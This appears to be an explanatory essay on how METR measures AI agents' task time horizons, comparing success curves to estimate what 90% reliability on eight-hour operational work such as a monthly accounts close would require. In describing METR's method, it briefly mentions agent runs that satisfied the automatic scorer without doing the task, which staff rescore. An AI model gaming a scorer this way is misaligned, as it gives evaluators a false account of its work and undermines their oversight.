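# From 50% success on one-hour tasks to 90% reliability on eight-hour operational tasks: what would have to be demonstrated

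## What the two milestones mean and where AI agents stand

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so that it can work through a task in many steps, such as opening a file, running a program, checking the result and trying something else. Researchers commonly describe how capable agents are by the length of the tasks they complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than how long the agent takes.

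In early 2025 the best agents began to complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a person around an hour. A much stronger claim is that an agent can complete nine in ten operational tasks that each take a skilled person an eight-hour working day. The tasks are eight times as long, and the failure rate has to fall from one half to one tenth. The kind of work also changes, from the automatically scored technical exercises behind the one-hour result to work that keeps an organisation running.

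### An operational task: closing the monthly accounts

An operational task is a coherent piece of the work of keeping something running. It involves other people and records or systems that persist after the task ends, and mistakes have consequences. Examples include restoring a failed customer database and replanning a week's deliveries after a warehouse floods.

A hypothetical company of twelve people has about 300 bank transactions a month. At the start of each month, its bookkeeper spends eight hours closing the previous month's accounts. She downloads the bank statement, matches each payment to an invoice or a bill, and writes to colleagues about payments she cannot explain. She records wages, depreciation of equipment, and costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for. Then she calculates the sales tax, checks that the balances agree, locks the month's accounts so nobody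 can change them, and sends the owner a report.

Mistakes in early entries carry into later work. Suppose a bookkeeper records a €4,000 payment against the wrong customer's invoice at nine in the morning. The bank balance still matches the books, so nothing looks wrong. The invoice that was actually paid stays on the unpaid list, and that afternoon the company sends a reminder to a customer who owes nothing. Once she locks the month, the mistake passes into the next month's opening balances. An agent doing this work could likewise carry out every later step correctly, given the earlier entries, and still produce wrong accounts.

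This dependence makes the close one eight-hour task rather than 300 small ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the Berkeley non-profit that produced the one-hour figure, makes the same distinction. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. For the same reason, sorting 300 receipts into categories would count as 300 short tasks, however long it took.

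### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on one-hour tasks of the kind METR uses. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because tasks must be easier for the agent to succeed four times in five.

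METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task under generally the same instructions and tools that the agent will have. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. The timings rest on few attempts, typically about four per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timing and used a value from an expert instead.

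METR then tests the agent, first on a small development set, where staff choose the surrounding software and fix spurious failures. On the main set, it launches six independent runs per task. Each run is one attempt from start to finish, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff then look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scorer without doing the task, and rescore them.

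To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and the outer logarithm is natural. The number α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls each time t doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α/β. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

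The slope therefore matters a good deal for reliability, the rate of success over a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave METR's original figures for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures fairly describe the same runs, and the nearly elevenfold drop between them corresponds to a β of about 0.4.

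A horizon is thus a point on a curve that METR fits to all its tasks at once, from those that take seconds to those that take many hours, so it depends on whether the curve has the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve and found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of that time. On their analysis, moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a difference of a few minutes between two agents there carries little information.

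### What a horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task in a few hours, and working for thirty hours does not show that an agent has a thirty-hour horizon.

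An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job. The professionals METR times start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks their times are probably longer than those of someone who does equivalent work every day. The bookkeeper in the example has closed the same company's accounts many times and knows which supplier always bills late. Work that takes her eight hours might take a newcomer fourteen, so "an eight-hour task" is ambiguous unless the tester states whose time it refers to.

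METR has listed ways the tasks differ from operational work, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph* to attack the benchmark. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds features of office work that such tasks lack: one job connects to another, goals shift, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. The monthly accounts have nearly all of these features. For example, a colleague has to answer an email before the bookkeeper can place a payment, and a wrong reminder annoys a customer.

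Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That seems too harsh for software tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is generally a good guide to how difficult METR's tasks are for AI. It is more convincing for bookkeeping. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. It also found similar growth in other fields from quite different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon on software could therefore have a horizon of minutes, or of many hours, on monthly accounts.

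### Two meanings of a success percentage

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never, or it might solve each task half of the time.

METR tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded on every run for around a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass six runs out of six a little more than half the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53), so a perfect record over six runs cannot distinguish a task the agent always completes from one it occasionally fails.

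The distinction matters just as much at 90%. Imagine two agents that each close the monthly accounts of ten companies and get 90% of the closes right. The first always succeeds with nine of the companies and always fails with the tenth, which trades in foreign currencies. The second fails with each company about one month in ten, unpredictably. If its failures are independent, a given company has only a 28% chance of twelve correct closes in a year. Somebody has to check all ten companies every month with the second agent, whereas with the first, only the tenth company needs a bookkeeper. Repeating a run may correct the second agent's failures, provided someone can recognise a bad result, but it won't help the first agent with the tenth company.

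In one of their statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian treat repeated runs of one agent on the same task as correlated. Because of this correlation, six runs on one set of accounts provide less information than one run on each of six sets.

### From one hour to the limit of the test

The one-hour milestone comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 56 minutes, with a confidence interval from 28 to 94 minutes, in Time Horizon 1.0, the set of estimates it began publishing in March 2025.

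In early 2026 METR replaced this with Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed, at 60 minutes. But GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same. METR attributes most such changes to the new mix of tasks and random noise, and a smaller share to the new software for running the tests. Because a horizon depends on the suite as well as the agent, a figure quoted without its suite is incomplete.

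The 80% horizons in the table below for o3, an OpenAI model, and for GPT-5 come from METR's GPT-5 report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, the 50% figure comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The 80% figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the commentator Naam read it off METR's chart.

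| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon, version 1.0 (interval) | 50% horizon, version 1.1 (interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | 20 min (1.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | 25 min (1.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | 27 min (1.0) |
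| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | roughly 16 h | about 4 h (1.1) |

METR published the version 1.1 figures for the first four models before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, so its current values for those models may differ somewhat.

The 50% horizon has grown quickly on both suites. At the frontier, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Counting only models since 2023, it doubled every 131 days on version 1.1. But the confidence intervals widen as the horizons lengthen, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

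By February 2026 METR's task suite had also begun to be too easy for the best agents. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. That model's figure of roughly 16 hours is best read as a sign that it had reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

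The 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 27 minutes during 2025, while the 50% horizon roughly tripled. If Naam's reading is right, the 80% horizon then grew about ninefold between METR's December and May measurements. Some of that pattern may be an artefact of METR's standard method, which fits a separate slope for each agent, because a small error in the slope changes the 80% horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier finding within METR that a single slope for all agents predicts unseen results better. With a single slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the slow growth followed by a sudden increase would largely disappear. The four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a rounded value from a chart, but readers can compute a precise number from METR's published run data.

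METR does not report a 90% horizon. It explains that very high success rates, such as 99%, would take many more tasks to measure and would be much more sensitive to a few broken tasks. These problems are also part of why nobody can read a 90% horizon off the existing curve.

### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the outdated task suite in two ways. One was to study a few hard problems closely. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five tasks to test capabilities over ten business days. They included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show a lot about how an agent works, but they can't give a reliable success rate for a whole class of work.

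The other was a revision of the time-horizon measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but agents remained weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding.

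Two of the new tests show what "judgment" covers. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating seems at odds with the finding that no design was useful, but perhaps the bar marks competent work and a design has to be better than that to be useful to a specialist. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

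The accounts example includes both kinds of work. Software can check whether the bank balance agrees with the ledger, but deciding whether a €900 payment to a hardware shop was a repair or an investment in equipment takes judgment, and the decision changes the month's profit. A finding that agents are strong where a program can check the answer and weaker elsewhere therefore doesn't give a single forecast for the whole close, but it suggests which steps a tester should watch.

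Some of the time horizons quoted for the strongest models of late 2026 are projections. Forecasters derive them from a model's score on a general capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon among earlier models. Naam cites one such estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam also compares projected 80% horizons with internal data from Google and OpenAI, and the ratios in that comparison imply projections of roughly six and nine hours. If these projections are right, an agent would have close to an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks like METR's. But the conversion extends the earlier relation beyond the range in which METR trusts its own measurements, and it assumes tasks with clear instructions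 and an automatic scorer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents succeeded unaided on 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks in the company's own research work.

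## How far 50% at one hour is from 90% at eight hours

A rough way to compare the two milestones is to treat an eight-hour task as eight independent one-hour steps that must all succeed, and to assume the agent can't repair a failed step. An agent that gets each step right half the time would then complete the whole task with probability 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. To complete 90% of eight-hour tasks, it would have to get each step right with probability 0.9^(1/8), or 98.7%. Its failure rate per hour of work would have to fall from 50% to 1.3%.

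Dividing a task into smaller steps means each step must be more reliable to reach the same overall success rate. The agent that closes the monthly accounts has to place 300 payments. If a single misplaced payment spoils the close, the agent can misplace only about one payment in 2,850 to succeed 90% of the time, even if it does everything else perfectly. That is about one mistake every nine or ten months.

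Neither assumption fits the close well. The agent may notice a mistake and fix it, for example when the bank balance disagrees with the ledger. The steps also aren't independent, because tidy company records make all of them easier. Researchers therefore use curves that describe how measured success falls with task length.

### The 50% horizon that 90% at eight hours would require

METR's headline figures are 50% horizons, so one way to measure the gap is by the 50% horizon an agent would need for its 90% horizon to reach eight hours. The required 50% horizon depends on how gradually success falls as tasks get longer. If success falls gradually, an agent that completes 90% of eight-hour tasks will still complete half of tasks many times longer.

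The simplest curve assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need, much as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in any minute. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the task's human time, the chance of success is

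S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 90% horizon is then ln 0.9 / ln 0.5, or about 15%, of the 50% horizon. A 90% horizon of eight hours therefore requires a 50% horizon of about 53 hours.

METR's logistic curve, which statisticians call log-logistic when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of time, falls more gradually on long tasks. Solved for the chance of success, it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here and below, β is the slope in METR's earlier formula divided by ln 2 (about 0.69), because this formula uses the natural logarithm of time instead of the base-2 logarithm. Setting S to 90% at eight hours gives h = 8 × 9^(1/β) hours.

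The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last, adds one number to Ord's curve:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant when the shape parameter κ is 1, falls during the task when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Reaching 90% success on eight-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of 8 × 6.58^(1/κ) hours, where 6.58 is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9.

| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 1 hour | Doublings from 16 hours | 80% horizon needed |
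|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 53 h | 5.7 | 1.7 | 17 h |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 72 h | 6.2 | 2.2 | 18 h |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 125 h | 7.0 | 3.0 | 22 h |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 185 h | 7.5 | 3.5 | 28 h |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 310 h | 8.3 | 4.3 | 31 h |

The table shows the horizon each curve requires, not when an agent will reach it. The 16-hour column starts from METR's rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting instead from the 30 to 40 hours projected for the strongest models of late 2026, the constant-hazard curve requires less than one further doubling, and the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 requires three or slightly more.

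On the same curves, an agent with a 16-hour 50% horizon should complete between 60% and 71% of eight-hour tasks. To reach 90%, its failure rate on those tasks would have to fall by a factor of about three or four. The predictions vary much more for an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon. It should complete 0.4% of eight-hour tasks under a constant hazard, 9% under the Weibull curve, and between 11% and 22% under the three log-logistic curves.

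The steepness of the curve affects the required 50% horizon more than its mathematical family does. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.73 have the same 80% horizon for a given 50% horizon, and they require 50% horizons of 185 and 160 hours to reach 90% at eight hours. Estimates of the slope change the requirement more. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a slope of 0.58 and a required horizon of about 340 hours. A later refit by Ruiqi Zhao, a data scientist, implies 73 hours for the same model on METR's older suite and 124 hours on the newer one.

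*Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026) reports that METR's current suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so none of the required 50% horizons can be measured on it. Testing an agent directly on eight-hour tasks would be much quicker than establishing that it succeeds half the time on tasks of 100 or 300 hours. Where an 80% horizon is available, it may also be a better starting point, because the required 80% horizons in the table's last column range only from 17 to 31 hours.

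### Whether the hazard rate falls during a task

Ord originally argued that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard would also arise naturally if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the task, because a task twice as long then gives twice as many chances to fail. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

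The humans in METR's data did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The difference could also come from averaging over people of different ability. Ord pointed out that averaging over easy and hard tasks could affect the results for AI agents in a similar way.

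In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, with a shape parameter of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. If these values describe how risk changes during a task, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well as one without it, but the shape parameter was below 1 for every model. The following month Ord changed position, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

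Hamilton also found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord noted that the data don't settle which curve to use, and that the choice matters a great deal at very high reliability, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one.

Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task affects when a supervisor should watch the agent most closely. If it falls, the bookkeeper should concentrate on the first hours of the close, because an agent that has matched the payments correctly is unlikely to go wrong later. If it rises, perhaps because small mistakes build on each other, she should concentrate on the final entries and the tax calculation.

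### Why METR's curve cannot answer the question

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) formally sets out a flaw in Hamilton's and Ord's reading. METR observes each task at only one length, so its curve compares different tasks. The pattern across short and long tasks can come from the mix of tasks as easily as from anything that happens during a run.

Suppose half of an accounting firm's clients keep tidy records and half keep messy ones. In each hour of a close, the agent has a 2% chance of failing with a tidy client and a 50% chance with a messy one, no matter how long it has been working. Overall, it succeeds on 74% of one-hour closes. If every client carried the same 26% hourly risk, the agent would succeed on 0.74⁸, or 9%, of eight-hour closes. It actually succeeds on 43%, nearly all of them for tidy clients. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes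 less likely to fail as it works.

Zhao proved that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can reproduce METR's log-logistic curve exactly. The proof uses a classical theorem that a curve starting at 100% success is a weighted average of constant-hazard curves if it falls, its fall keeps slowing, and its higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. The log-logistic curve meets these conditions whenever β is 1 or less.

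The proof also works for other hazards. If each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, success depends on time only through t^k. When time is measured in t^k, METR's curve has a slope of β/k, and the same argument applies as long as k is at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8 is thus compatible with a hazard that falls during each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). More tasks would make the curve more precise, but they would not help to choose between the three. In this model, a slope above 1 would rule out a constant or falling hazard.

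### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Under a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed in two separate eight-hour runs of a task as in a single sixteen-hour run at the same hazard, because both involve sixteen hours of risk. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, and so for any mix of them. The curve for the chance that two runs both succeed is therefore the single-run curve shifted by exactly one doubling of human time.

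If the hazard rises during a task, the shift is less than one doubling, because the later hours are riskier and a single run less than twice as long carries as much risk as two separate runs. A falling hazard makes the shift larger than one doubling. If tasks follow a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, the shift is 1/k doublings, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks.

Zhao estimated this shift from METR's public records of individual runs, and no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling. The data therefore don't support the view that the hazard falls during a task, though they don't rule it out for every model. For the five strongest models on the Time Horizon 1.0 suite, the estimated shifts were between 0.24 and 0.43 doublings and all five intervals lay below one, which suggests that the hazard rises. These estimates compare only runs that METR launched at different times,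 because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a server fault.

A related analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao discusses, supports the same conclusion. The 50% horizon for succeeding on all four runs of a task was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding on a single run. A constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

The evidence from the newer suite is weaker. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one. Among the five models for which Zhao could compare runs launched at different times, three had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did. It is therefore hard to know how much of the result comes from the agents and how much from METR's estimates of task length.

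All of these results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. One is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which could easily be false if the longest tasks in the suite are also unusually awkward. Another is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of an eight-hour task. Without the second assumption, a small shift may only mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI increases faster than the time people need to complete them.

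Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths. For the accounts, one version could end after the agent has matched the payments, another after the tax calculation and a third after the whole close. Experiments that record errors within a run can also help. One such study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), concluded that the hazard accelerates.

The distances in the table depend only on the overall curve, so they hold whichever account of the hazard is right. *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic models describe different levels of the same data. On this view, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which model is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates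 across tasks, estimated from repeated attempts, as well as a fitted curve.

### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, as GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours showed. Nguyen and Fithian observed that when an agent tried a task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

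In a February 2026 analysis that Zhao summarises, Jonas Moss built these differences into the statistical model by giving each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. This separates two easily confused curves, the agent's success on a typical task of a given length and its average success over all tasks of that length. The average curve is flatter because it includes unusually hard and easy tasks, so it falls to 80% at a shorter task length. Moss found that allowing for these differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

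Suppose an agent completes the monthly close correctly 95% of the time for each of nine clients, but only 30% of the time for a tenth that trades in foreign currencies. It exceeds the 90% standard on a typical client, but its average success rate across all ten is 88.5%. A claim that an agent succeeds on nine in ten operational tasks is about this average, so a tester can't support it with a horizon for typical tasks.

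### How much the modelling choices matter

METR's method may account for part of the flatness in its curves, which would make the distance look greater than it is. Barry's note examines several such effects, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

Failures on very short tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the fitted curve. A log-logistic curve predicts near-certain success on the easiest tasks, so occasional failures there flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

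These short-task failures complicate the statistics, but they also matter to anyone who needs reliability. If an agent fails one trivial task in 200, as assumed in one of Barry's alternative models, those failures make up half of what a 99% standard allows but only a twentieth of what a 90% standard allows. The flattening of the curve is therefore the bigger concern for the eight-hour claim.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because they blur the relation between task length and success. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. One method of correcting for these errors lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36% and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Barry is very unsure how large the effect is, and would not rule out a reduction of anywhere from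 0 to 60% in the 50% horizon for recent models in general.

Task selection matters more than most of these choices. Its effect, which METR's confidence intervals already include, is often a factor of two in either direction. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found the high scores legitimate.

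The log-logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best among the dozen or so curves that Barry compared. Barry's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under that method imply a slope of about 0.84. At that slope, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 110 hours to reach 90% success at eight hours, which is almost seven doublings from one hour. The table's row for a slope of 0.8 is therefore the most defensible single working estimate for tasks like METR's. Nobody has fitted a curve to monthly closes, so their slope might be quite different.

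### Whether the 90% horizon will follow the same trend

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have, because those two trends are very similar. Ord reports that in METR's original analysis, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If the 90% horizon grows at the same rate, it will follow the 50% horizon after a delay, so progress at 50% is a good guide to progress at 90%.

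The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and that better performance on tasks near an agent's 20% horizon can even lower its 80% horizon. A 90% horizon from the same curve would add no new information, because its distance from the 50% horizon, measured in doublings, is always 1.58 times the 80% horizon's distance.

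METR's argument is valid if the slope stays the same from one model to the next. As Ord observed, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor only if the whole curve stretches, which means the hazard rate falls by that factor everywhere. A new model that improves mainly on long, difficult tasks but still makes occasional mistakes on ordinary ones will have a longer 50% horizon and a flatter curve, and its 90% horizon may barely increase.

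As a check, the table below lists Zhao's 50% horizons alongside the 80% and 90% horizons calculated from the slopes Zhao fitted to the newer suite. Zhao's 50% horizons differ somewhat from METR's own because Zhao processed the data differently.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 50% horizon needed for 90% at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 188 min | 41 min | 17 min | 91 h |
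| GPT-5 | 241 min | 42 min | 15 min | 127 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 min | 52 min | 19 min | 124 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 min | 68 min | 18 min | 300 h |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew three and a half times, the 80% horizon grew by about two thirds, and the 90% horizon stayed at around a quarter of an hour. Taken at face value, these trends are far from parallel. The 50% horizon needed for 90% reliability on eight-hour tasks at first grew faster than the models' actual 50% horizon, rising from 91 hours for o3 to 127 for GPT-5. It had reached 300 hours by Claude Opus 4.6.

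The slopes in the table are uncertain. Each comes from limited data, and the failures on short tasks that Barry describes could flatten the curves of the strongest models in particular. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* called the trend in slopes quite noisy and reported that, across companies, it became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. Claude Mythos Preview may not continue the trend at all. Its rough figures of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80% imply a slope of 1, about the same as METR originally found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

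Barry's finding that a single slope predicts best also favours METR's view, since it suggests that much of the variation in slope between AI models is noise. But a single-slope fit assumes parallel trends from the outset, and how well it predicts results across all tasks is only indirect evidence about the region near 90%, where the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR's expectation is reasonable as a default, but the published data are too noisy to confirm or refute it.

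Even if the 50% and 90% horizons grew at the same rate, the 90% horizon would lag well behind. With a slope of 0.84, it reaches any given length 3.8 doublings after the 50% horizon does. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, this lag is about sixteen months. It would be just under a year under a constant hazard and nearly two years with a slope of 0.6. All three figures assume that growth continues at the rate METR measured on its own tasks. Growth on real work may be slower. Naam points out that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

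## Choosing and timing the eight-hour tasks

METR's curves describe software tasks, so a direct test of the claim about operational work needs its own set of eight-hour tasks. An agent's score depends heavily on which tasks go into that set. In OpenAI's own research work, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The same agents would score 46% on a test with equal numbers of the three kinds, but 69% if eight tasks in every ten were monitoring and the other two were one of each remaining kind.

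### Defining the population and drawing from it

The tester should therefore begin by writing down the population, which is all the work that the claim covers, precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given piece of work belongs to it. For the accounts example, it could be monthly closes at companies in one country that have 5 to 50 employees and 100 to 1,000 bank transactions a month, and whose own bookkeepers take 6 to 11 hours per close. This range is narrow enough for an average success rate to be meaningful. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.84, an agent that succeeds on 90% of eight-hour tasks would succeed on 92% of six-hour tasks and 87% of eleven-hour ones.

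METR had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks when it enlarged its suite. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changed the measured trend.

Next, the tester lists real work that fits the definition and draws from the list at random. For example, an accounting firm with 400 suitable clients has 4,800 monthly closes a year, from which the tester could draw 60. People who pick by hand tend to favour work with complete records and a clear right answer, because it is easier to set up and score. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software agents, was filtered in a similar way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, describes it as a set of real problems from large open-source projects, limited to those that were well specified and that a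 program could check.

Such a filter can determine whether an agent reaches 90%. Suppose 60% of the firm's clients keep tidy records, and the agent closes the month's books correctly 97% of the time for those clients but only 70% of the time for the rest. Its success rate over all clients is 86%. If the tester leaves out half of the untidy clients as unsuitable for automation, the rate rises to 90%. The tester should keep every randomly drawn task that fits the definition, and should publish how many tasks were dropped and why.

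A claim about operational work in general needs several task populations, such as work on accounts, deliveries and computer systems, and a rule for weighting them. One sensible rule is to weight each population by the hours people spend on it. A high score on monthly closes alone supports only a claim about monthly closes.

### One eight-hour task or a shift of short ones

An eight-hour shift of short tasks doesn't belong in the set, just as sorting 300 receipts doesn't count as one long task. If an agent answers 48 ten-minute customer questions in a shift and gets 90% of them right, another week of the same work would provide no evidence about longer tasks. Getting all 48 right in nine shifts out of ten would be much harder, since it requires a success rate of 99.8% per question, but it would still provide evidence only about ten-minute tasks.

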